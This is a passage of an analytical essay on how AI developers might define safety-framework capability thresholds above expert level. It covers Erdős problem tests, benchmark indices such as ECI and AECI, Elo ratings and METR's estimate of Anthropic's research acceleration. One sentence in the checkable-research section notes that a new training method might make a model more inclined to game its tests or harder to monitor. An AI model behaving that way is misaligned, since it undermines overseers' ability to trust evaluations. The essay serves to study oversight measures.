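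But a threshold needs more from a test than honest reporting, and unsolved problems have three weaknesses in that role.

Once a problem's solution appears, later models may learn it in training, so a second success is weak evidence of capability. Epoch AI retires solved problems from the older test and therefore publishes no percentage scores. In the Erdős test, evaluators can still compare models on the remaining problems, and several models can attempt a fresh problem at the same time. Neither approach gives a developer a fixed level to write into a framework now and apply in two years, because the set of problems will have changed.

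Nobody knows how hard a problem is until someone solves it. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solvable with a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed. GPT-6 Astra solved the oldest problem on their list, which Erdős posed in 1931, in two of four attempts, one of which cost $405. Epoch has withdrawn problems from the older test because a solution turned out not to be notable enough, or because the checking program would have missed correct answers. A threshold of ten solved problems would therefore mean quite different things depending on which ten were solved.

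Failure on an unsolved problem rules out very little, which is the most serious weakness for a safety framework. Failure on a FrontierMath problem of the old kind at least means that the system did not do something a person has done. An unsolved problem may have no solution in the required form, and Epoch AI guesses that this is true of 10–40% of the unsolved problems in its older test. A system may also find a proof and fail to write it in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model's proof of one Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used. The budget may also be too small. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, which cost over $220,000 in all, GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems, two of them in only one attempt out of three.

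Later results show how weak a rule-out based on this test would have been. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that by October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of the list. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. A developer that had cited the 3% score in September as evidence that AI could rarely solve such problems would have had to withdraw the claim within two months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the Erdős test fixed the budget and the later solvers had no set limit. However, a safety framework has to account for what a system can do without a fixed budget.

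### How much of AI research a computer can check

Mathematics is unusually easy to check. The top thresholds concern AI research, parts of which are also easy to check. Epoch AI lists PostTrainBench, which measures how well a system carries out the later stages of training a model, and AlgoTune, which measures how much a system speeds up numerical programs. Like TasteVal, both allow scores above the human level.

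In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes a new rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. The agent trains a small model with the old rule and reaches a certain loss in ten hours on one machine. With the new rule, it reaches the same loss in eight. The developer repeats both runs 20 times from different random starts, and the saving holds. This mechanical check is sound provided the agent could not tamper with the measurement or train on the test data, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the rule. The same measure can also register much larger gains. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

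They add that a fuller measure would allow for scale and for what the model can do afterwards. Checking these is expensive. Suppose the method saves 20% on the small model, 15% with ten times the computing and 10% with a hundred times. If the saving keeps falling by five percentage points with each tenfold increase, it will reach zero at 10,000 times the computing, and the largest training runs use millions of times as much as the small one. If it levels off at 10%, the method would save a lot of money on those runs. The small runs fit both predictions, so only a very large run would show which is right. For a comparison as clean as the small one, the developer would have to do that run twice, once with each rule. In practice it would probably train one model and compare the loss with a forecast. It would also need to finish the later training stages to find out whether the lower loss had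 made the model more capable.

These measurements would not cover everything that matters about the proposal, such as whether a new weight-adjustment rule was the right thing to work on. Adamczewski and Bloom note the same limit in their own test, which measures solving problems and not finding them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it. The developer could wait and see how useful the rule turned out to be, but it would never learn what the agent would have found by studying something else. The measurements would also not cover the effect on alignment. A new training method might make a model more inclined to game its tests, or make its reasoning harder to monitor, even while the loss fell exactly as promised. The developer can test for side effects it has thought of, but it would discover any others later,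 if at all.

How much this gap matters depends on which part of research drives AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad abilities needed elsewhere in the economy. In their model, narrow abilities alone could set off accelerating progress, because improved algorithms make AI systems better at finding further improvements. If so, the danger the frameworks are meant to address lies largely in work that computers can score, and mechanical tests are more useful than the argument implies. But they also consider that AI might become very good at some kinds of optimisation and not others. The remaining work would then slow progress, and high scores would exaggerate the danger. Nobody has yet measured which case is closer to the truth. Until then, a developer can treat a high mechanical score as a warning, but a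 low score on the checkable part is poor evidence about the rest.

### Withdrawing the instructions

*ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), named for artificial superintelligence, is one attempt to test more of the research process. Its 60 projects cover 11 sciences, from astronomy to robotics, and took more than 31,000 hours of experts' time to build. The AI system being tested attempts each project under four sets of instructions, with the same data, required outputs and scoring. In one project, it has to predict a later state of a changing two-dimensional pattern from snapshots. The first set of instructions gives the equation and a step-by-step recipe for solving it. The second gives only a description of suitable methods, and the third gives only the goal and the data. The fourth adds irrelevant material to the goal and data as a distraction.

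| Instructions | Average of 18 set-ups | Best system without guidance (GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method and procedure | 50.91 | 71.78 |
| Method only | 29.10 | 49.57 |
| Goal and data only | 26.62 | 51.60 |
| Goal and data, plus distractions | 26.99 | 50.41 |

Removing the procedure lowers scores by almost 22 points on average, which accounts for most of the loss. Removing the method as well lowers them by only another 2.5. Zhou and colleagues conclude that systems have more trouble turning a method into working research than choosing one. The tests predate GPT-6 Astra, so the scores probably understate what the best systems can do now.

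Experts play the same part in the scoring at every level of guidance. Each project's author writes a program that must generate the same reference result every time, and decides how much each part of the answer counts. This may do little harm in the pattern project, since an author who knows the hidden equation can compute the right prediction however clever the solver is. Where the reference depends on the author's choice of method, a system with a better method gains nothing and could lose marks for a different answer. The authors also chose the question and the data, so ASI-Bench tests independence in only one stage of research.

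The gap between a system's scores with and without experts' instructions could still be useful for setting a threshold. It was about 20 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and would be zero for a system that no longer benefited from the instructions. If a system scored clearly higher without them, that would suggest its own methods were better than the experts', although the reference results would still limit how large its lead could appear.

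## Scales that do without a human reference

Premise 5 is that once people can no longer set a scale's levels, no other scale takes its place. The most obvious candidates take their levels from AI systems. A *capability index* combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model. A rating, like those in chess, is based on direct comparisons between models. Neither requires measuring how well a person would do.

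### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Educational testers developed *item response theory* to compare students who had sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI, and Epoch AI uses a version of their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is

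score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the S-shaped curve that METR fits to its time horizons, so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. But METR's task lengths come from people, while here a program estimates *D* from the models' scores, along with *C* and *a*.

Suppose benchmarks X and Y each have a slope of 1. Model P scores 50% on X, model Q scores 88% on X and 12% on Y, and model R scores 50% on Y. If X's difficulty is set at zero, P's ability is also zero. Q's score of 88% on X puts its ability at two, and its score of 12% on Y puts its ability two units below Y's difficulty, so Y's difficulty and R's ability are both four. R is therefore four units better than P. The two can be compared without taking the same test because Q took both. The formula also predicts that R would score 98% on X and P would score 2% on Y, which a tester could check.

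Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but enough models had benchmarks in common to connect the rest. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. For example, adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two.

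Anthropic introduced its own version, the AECI, in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few tests and models link Anthropic's data to Epoch's, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

### Where the index runs out

The formula sets no upper limit on *C*. But suppose a new model S gets 99 of 100 questions right on benchmark Y, the hardest available. Its estimated ability is 8.6. One more wrong answer would lower the estimate to 7.9, and a perfect score would make it infinite. In the middle of the range, one question changes the estimate by only 0.04. To measure S's ability properly, testers need a harder benchmark on which it fails a fair share of the questions.

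Under Epoch's rules, a model gets an ECI score only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on everything would therefore have no ECI score.

There are already too few suitable tests for the leading models. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were below the level of Mythos Preview, so that model's score had wide error bars. In September, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 an AECI of about 162, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169. The interval extends nearly twice as far above the estimate as below it, as one would expect when few benchmarks are hard enough to rule out a higher ability.

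The maintainers of an index have to keep adding harder tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs a different composite index, dropped the science test GPQA Diamond in September because models had saturated it, and added long office-work projects. But new tests can also be too hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model scores near the bottom of the curve. In the example above, if Q had scored 5% on Y instead of 12%, Y and R would both have moved up by almost a whole unit. Most models solved nothing on the Erdős test, so it would be a poor anchor too.

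The supply of hard tests also affects what the index measures. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra scored 166 on the general ECI and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version limited to software engineering, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. If mathematics were the only field with unsaturated benchmarks left, the general index would in effect rank the best models by mathematics. Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly to do AI research might therefore have the capabilities the frameworks are meant to detect and still get an unremarkable score.

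An index makes human baselines unnecessary, so premise 2 does not hold for all tests. But an index still requires benchmarks that someone can score, so it can measure performance above expert level only where scoring methods work.

### Rating models against one another

Chess players' ratings depend only on their results against one another. In the usual system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

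1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. This is the same curve again, with the opponent's rating in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Chess programs passed the best human players long ago, and people still rate them by having them play each other.

Testers could do the same for AI research. Two systems would get the same data and computing time, and the one that trained the better small model would win. Suppose system B beats the best experts in 10 of every 11 contests, C beats B equally often, and D beats C equally often. Each lead is 400 points, so D is 1,200 points above the experts and should lose to them about once in a thousand contests. Measuring that directly would take thousands of contests with experts. Each step in the chain needs far fewer, and only the first needs experts.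 The calculation assumes that the leads add up, which they may not if D has only learned to exploit C's weaknesses. Testers could check by matching D against B, which it should beat about 99% of the time.

Adding new opponents keeps an Elo scale from saturating as a fixed benchmark does, but the task can still leave no room for improvement. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so extra ability would not raise either one's rating. Most office work poses another problem, because no rule decides who won. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 an Elo rating of 1932 on a test of real-world work tasks. Such a rating depends on a judge's ability to tell which of two pieces of work is better, so it has the same weakness as expert refereeing.

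### From a rank to a threshold

Both methods can show that one system is better than another. But people applying a safety framework need to know whether a system can do something dangerous, and they can't tell that from a score of 166. Epoch calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves", and Ho and colleagues say it is unclear what a score of 3 on their scale means. Employers can also learn little from a high rank, as Epoch's tests of AI on its own work show. The October round used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In a later round, Hong found that six models fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

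A score can mark a danger level only if someone ties it to a consequence, for example by translating it into a unit people already understand. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating their ability scores to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The fit was good (*R*² of 0.85). Their formula converts GPT-5's score of 2.65 into a horizon of about three hours, somewhat longer than METR's direct estimate. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* attempts the same conversion for Mythos Preview, which had reached the limit of METR's tasks.

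This is useful just above the range that METR can measure. Much further up, it assumes that the relationship stays the same where nobody has timed a task, and it relies again on the human baselines that the index was supposed to replace. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses trends in pretraining loss and ECI together, but matching ECI to loss would not help here, because both are abstract numbers and neither would be tied to a practical consequence.

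Developers can also use precedent, which needs no human baseline. OpenAI has classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so a developer could treat any model that scores at least as high as Astra on a cybersecurity index as Critical until further tests show otherwise. Precedent can also help show that a model is below a threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the company's top threshold for AI research, and later found that Mythos 5.1 had a similar level of ability. This made it more plausible that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold, although Anthropic has not set that threshold at any AECI score.

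Precedent works best when the index measures the particular danger being assessed. It would have been wrong to infer from the general ECI that Fable 5.1 was no better than Astra at software engineering. Precedents also exist only for levels that some system has already reached and that testers have examined by other means. A developer most needs a threshold for the first system to reach a new level, but that system has no precedent.

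A model's ECI can shift without any change to the model, because Epoch refits all the scores together as new results come in. Lee gave Fable 5.1's ECI as 164, and by October 23 Mantell and Stewart gave it as 166. If a framework had set a limit at 165, Fable 5.1 would have crossed it between the two reports. A developer could avoid this by freezing the set of benchmarks, but those benchmarks would then saturate.

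Levels defined by the distance between known models would be somewhat more stable. Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in jumps as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This could help with the complaint, in the LessWrong post on OpenAI's red line, that nobody has defined a generation of improvement. But Ho and colleagues ask, without answering, what tasks a system two such jumps beyond today's best could do. Developers can also track how fast an index rises without knowing what any particular score means.

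### Levels described in words

A framework could instead start by describing the dangerous system and then look for a test. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt describes two levels at the top of a longer list. The lower levels depend on how much AI speeds up researchers' work, a measure Greenblatt thinks becomes less helpful once human work is obsolete.

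"Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" is AI that outperforms the best experts at virtually all mental work that people can do remotely, while being at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much. To show that a system qualified, testers would have to sample many kinds of remote work and compare the system with top experts on quality, time and cost. Because the definition is so broad, finding a few kinds of work on which experts still did better would be good evidence that the system didn't meet it, provided the testers had elicited the system's best performance. Even if the system succeeded on every task they tried, there would still be doubt about the tasks they hadn't.

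The comparison also limits the experts to AI that was publicly available by January 2023, since otherwise an expert could defer to the system being tested and simply repeat its answers. Experts who still work with only those older tools will become hard to find. Greenblatt dropped an earlier requirement that the AI cost half as much as the expert, because wages would fall and computing prices would rise once such systems existed.

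These difficulties are practical, and people can still serve as the reference. But this level, at which a system dominates experts everywhere, differs from expert-level AI research mainly in breadth. Greenblatt later added that full automation of AI research would probably come earlier, since reaching this level also requires overcoming weaknesses in areas such as vision. A developer that wanted its next threshold to mark greater ability at AI research would need a different definition.

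Greenblatt's highest level, "very generally superhuman" AI, is faster than people and far better than them at virtually all mental work. Greenblatt says that this level is much less precise and that it is very hard to say much about such systems. The definition doesn't specify what "far better" means, and direct comparison with people would soon stop helping, because a system that wins 99.9% of the time has almost no room to improve its record. With a chain of ratings, testers could require a system to be, say, 1,200 points above the best experts in each of 50 kinds of work, and check whether it was. But they would have no reason to choose 1,200 over 800 unless they knew what a system could do at 1,200 that it couldn't do at 800.

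Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, goes furthest in turning such words into a test. The scale, modelled on Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can use, runs from fixed automation to superintelligence. To count as superintelligent, a system must, among other requirements, beat teams of experts in every family of tasks under the same conditions. Chojecki suggests that the system's average lead in quality in each family should be at least twice the standard error of that lead.

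Chojecki's test specifies what testers must observe, but passing it shows only that a system is ahead of the experts, not how far ahead. The margin is the system's average lead divided by its standard error, which shrinks as testers add tasks. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1. A system with an average lead of 0.01 over 400 tasks has a margin of 2 and passes, while a system with three times that lead over 25 tasks has a margin of 1.5 and fails. Chojecki also lets the best automated systems stand in for the experts, in which case passing would show only that a system outranks its predecessors.

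A developer could fix the test by requiring the lead to be statistically significant and above a minimum size. The test would still have little room for levels above the first, because quality scores stop at 1. If a team of experts averages 0.9, no system can lead by more than 0.1, however much better it is.

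## Rate of progress as a threshold

A developer could learn little from an index score of 200 about what a system can do, but it could still see that its models' scores were rising twice as fast as before. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a comparison of this kind in their top thresholds for AI research. It is a ratio of two slopes:

*r* = *s*₁ / *s*₀

Here *s*₁ is how many points per year the best models now gain on some measure of capability, and *s*₀ is how many they gained per year in an earlier reference period. If models gain 30 points a year now and gained 15 a year then, *r* is 2.

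The zero point and unit of a capability index don't affect the ratio of the slopes, *r*. Multiplying every score by ten would multiply both slopes by ten and leave *r* at 2. But *r* does depend on the shape of the scale, such as whether it is linear or logarithmic. A time horizon that doubles every six months rises by the same amount each year on a logarithmic scale, so *r* is 1. Measured in hours, the same horizon gains four times as much each year as it did the year before. Developers therefore have to agree on a scale before they can agree on whether progress is accelerating.

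### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's July 2026 policy counts "dramatic acceleration", as well as AI's ability to replace the company's research staff, as crossing its top threshold. To meet the acceleration criterion, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares progress with both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, in each case without significant AI contributions to the research. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", rather than to more staff, more computing or general productivity, so that the trend would probably lead to even faster progress if it continued.

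Anthropic illustrates the doubling with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If each factor grows threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold growth. AI could not achieve this just by doubling the pace of algorithmic progress. If compute kept growing threefold, algorithms would contribute a factor of 9 and the total would be 27, only one and a half times the normal pace. Reaching 81 without faster compute growth would require a factor of 27 from algorithms, or three normal years of progress in one.

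Anthropic has rewritten this test several times. In March 2025 it described the threshold as a dramatic acceleration in "the rate of effective scaling". In February 2026 it changed the test to whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". It revised the test again in April, and in July it clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed level or slowed because new ideas were becoming harder to find. Anthropic reasoned that these forces might go on cancelling each other out. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with less and less human help, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

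One of OpenAI's criteria for Critical compares how long improvements take instead of comparing points. If a generation of improvement took 20 weeks in 2024, it would now have to take four, and that pace would have to last several months. That corresponds to an *r* of 5, so progress would have to speed up far more to reach OpenAI's threshold than Anthropic's.

If Anthropic crosses the threshold and then publishes a risk report too heavily redacted for outsiders to assess the risk, at least one external organisation must see a nearly complete version and publish its comments. If Anthropic crosses the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

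### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough published attempt to measure such a ratio is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on November 5. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent just over 11 weeks inside Anthropic, until October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they also saw employee surveys. The benchmark data covered unreleased models, but Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try them.

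METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a ratio nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's index, the AECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

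The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered without settling on either. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later gains look larger than they were. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores may be the misleading ones.

Adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with only the public models, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no change in slope, but the unreleased models make that hard to defend. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's published graph with the help of Claude Opus 5.5, allowing for both a jump at Mythos and a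 change in slope. The slope after the jump is still 1.63 times the earlier one.

| Data and method | *r* | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 | Bot Mutiny |
| Same, with other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 | Bot Mutiny |
| Before adding the newest internal models | about 1.7 | Mowshowitz |
| Jump at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 | dprkay |
| Same, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 | dprkay |
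| Models from all developers | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |

Progress accelerated in all of these analyses. None of the single estimates reaches 2, though the first falls short by too little to matter much. METR's judgement of "around twice" also drew on evidence that the public can't see. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

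Still, a threshold that only the developer and reviewers it invites can check is weaker than one that anyone can check. METR took no payment for the work and was free to disclose that redactions had occurred, but it acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

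### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, followed by the remark that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

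That is a fair complaint about any estimate so close to a limit. If the error on 1.97 is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is probably optimistic, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is therefore only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but a reader of the public version could easily have concluded that a factor of 2 had been ruled out.

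METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. OpenAI faced similar uncertainty in August and tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out a Critical ability. Under Anthropic's policy, models cross the threshold only if Anthropic determines that they have, so it can delay safeguards in doubtful cases.

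In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and read only the redacted public version, from which Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

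### Choosing the reference period

Whether Cotra is right depends heavily on *s*₀. If the best models now gain 30 points a year, *r* is 2 against a baseline of 15 and 1.5 against a baseline of 20. METR used the average slope over about 19 months, but Anthropic's policy calls for the fastest extended rate. If three generations within those 19 months improved at 20 points a year, a current gain of 30 would fall well short of the threshold. METR lists an unusually slow reference period among the reasons the true acceleration could be lower than its estimate.

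The baseline can also be too high. Researchers were already using AI to write code in 2025, and any help they got from it is part of *s*₀. Anthropic excludes periods in which AI contributed significantly, but it doesn't say when those periods began. An early cutoff leaves few generations of models to measure, and a late one includes some of the effect the test is supposed to detect.

Public data show an earlier acceleration of almost the same size. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on its own index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9, which matches METR's figure for Anthropic. AI was doing very little AI research in the spring of 2024, so the more likely explanation is the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Anyone looking only at the ratio would have mistaken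 the effect of a new training method for the start of automated AI research.

This episode also affects how demanding each threshold is. Suppose that progress before the change was about 8 points a year and that index points are the right unit. Two years of such progress in one would be 16 points, so Anthropic's February 2026 wording would have set the threshold barely above the ordinary pace of 2025. (Anthropic asked what a model could bring about, so ordinary progress alone would not have triggered the rule.) Under the July wording, with 15 points a year as the fastest earlier rate, the threshold is 30. The rate changed in the middle of OpenAI's reference year, so five times that year's rate could mean 40 points a year, based on the slope of early 2024, or 75, based on the slope of late 2024.

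All of this assumes that progress follows straight lines with occasional breaks. Epoch AI tested that shape against several others, including curves that steepen continuously. If progress follows such a curve, there is no steady earlier rate to use as a baseline. Suppose that models gain 10 points in one year, then 14, 20 and 28 in the next three. The final year's gain is 1.4 times the gain one year earlier, 2 times the gain two years earlier and 2.8 times the gain three years earlier. There is no particular point at which progress doubled, and a developer can get any of these ratios by choosing how far back to look.

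The measured rate of progress also depends on how models are dated. As Brinsa notes, METR's assessment uses the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. This puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Suppose two models are 10 points apart, and employees got the second four months after the first, but the public got it six months after. Progress is then 30 points a year by the employee dates and 20 by the public release dates.

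### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Anthropic's test requires a plausible link to automation because of cases like 2024. METR guessed that most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, is due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life". Most of the acceleration would therefore have come from people working with AI, not from AI working alone. Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI.

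Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as time to think of them, and a company whose researchers have become faster has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labor and research compute both double, progress doubles, since 2^0.55 is about 1.46, 2^0.45 is about 1.37, and their product is 2. If only labor increases, it has to rise about 3.5-fold to double progress. An observer who ignored the extra compute would therefore greatly overestimate AI's share of the increase. Tadepalli estimates that this share is below 50% after accounting for compute.

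METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this objection, because the compute researchers use for experiments is separate from the compute used in the final training run. Tadepalli's figure isn't conclusive either. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused the whole increase. That indirect effect probably should count when predicting whether acceleration will reinforce itself, but Anthropic's policy lists compute among the factors other than automation, which suggests that the effect shouldn't count under the policy.

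Hiring is another possible explanation. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of them called it the largest factor, according to dprkay. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted and METR labelled only as a non-AI factor.

The growth rate of a total can also rise while the growth rate of each part stays constant. Todd shows this with revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue has grown 3- to 4-fold each year and Anthropic's 10-fold. Their combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualised 8-fold in 2026, mainly because Anthropic became a larger share of the total. Something similar may have happened in training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts, began as a tiny share of training compute, so developers could expand it very quickly. *METR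 Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, which is 2.1 times as fast on a log scale. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute and can no longer outgrow the rest.

METR had access to Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and may well have allowed for this, but readers of the public version can't tell. The percentage of the increase attributed to AI determines the estimate of how fast progress would have been without it. With *r* at 1.9, the increase is 0.9 times the old pace. Progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old pace if AI accounts for 80% of that increase, and more than 1.45 times if AI accounts for less than half.

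These figures bear on Cotra's conclusion because Anthropic's test requires progress at double the fastest earlier rate and also at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is only about 1.6 times as fast as progress at 1.2 times that pace, and at most 1.3 times as fast as progress at 1.45 times. On that reading, Anthropic may be close to meeting the first requirement but some way from meeting the second. The calculation is crude because it simply adds the causes together, and Anthropic could reasonably interpret its own wording differently. But the wording needs more work if two careful readers can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

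### Waiting for a slope

A developer can test a single model in a few weeks, but to estimate a slope it needs several models, released or finished over several months. If two models' AECI scores were each as uncertain as that of Claude Mythos 5.1, whose interval ran from 158 to 169, and their errors were independent, the difference between the scores would have a margin of error of nearly 8 points. Progress at 30 points a year would take a little more than six months to exceed progress at 15 points a year by that much. Before then, the developer couldn't reliably distinguish doubled progress from normal progress.

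The estimate is rough. More models would shorten the wait, and errors common to both scores would partly cancel. But in those six months models would gain 15 points, three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's public index. The delays in Anthropic's case were comparable. METR's review of the July 15 models came out on November 5, and by then the best models had gained another nine points, at the slope of about 29 points a year that dprkay read from the graph.

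OpenAI's version requires the faster pace to last for some time before the criterion is met. If a generation takes four weeks instead of 20 and the pace has to hold for three months, more than three generations will pass before anyone can declare the criterion met. At the 2024 pace, those generations would have taken over a year. OpenAI can also classify a model as Critical because it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, so it doesn't have to rely on the pace criterion alone.

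Anthropic tries to avoid the problem by including the words "observe or expect" in its threshold, so a company that trusts its forecasts may act on a doubling before it happens. This is sensible, but it replaces a measurement with a prediction, and the material METR saw but could not publish included forecasts.

### Rate and level

Systems can be extremely capable and still improve slowly. Suppose AI does nearly all of a laboratory's research, but ideas have become so hard to find that people alone would manage only 5 points a year. With AI, the laboratory keeps up its old pace of 15 points a year. Research is three times as fast as it would be with people alone, but *r* is 1. After four years, the laboratory's models have gained 60 points, three times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, but its rate of progress has not come near the threshold.

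Anthropic considered this case in July and chose to leave it out, as its ruling on steady progress shows. Its reasoning is sound if the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. But models at the end of those four years might have abilities that no safeguard was designed for. They would probably have met Anthropic's other criterion, replacing its whole research staff. The policy has no level above that point. A developer that relied on rates would treat a system slightly better than its researchers the same as one vastly better, provided both improved at the same speed.

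The opposite error is also possible, because a company that copies its rivals can improve quickly while remaining behind them. Anthropic's own models may be a small example. dprkay found that the Opus models had been gaining almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models, and suspects that Anthropic had been training Opus on Mythos's outputs. Measuring only Opus would make acceleration look more dramatic, even though the best models were improving no faster. A framework that uses rates would at least have to measure them at the frontier.

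### What a rate adds

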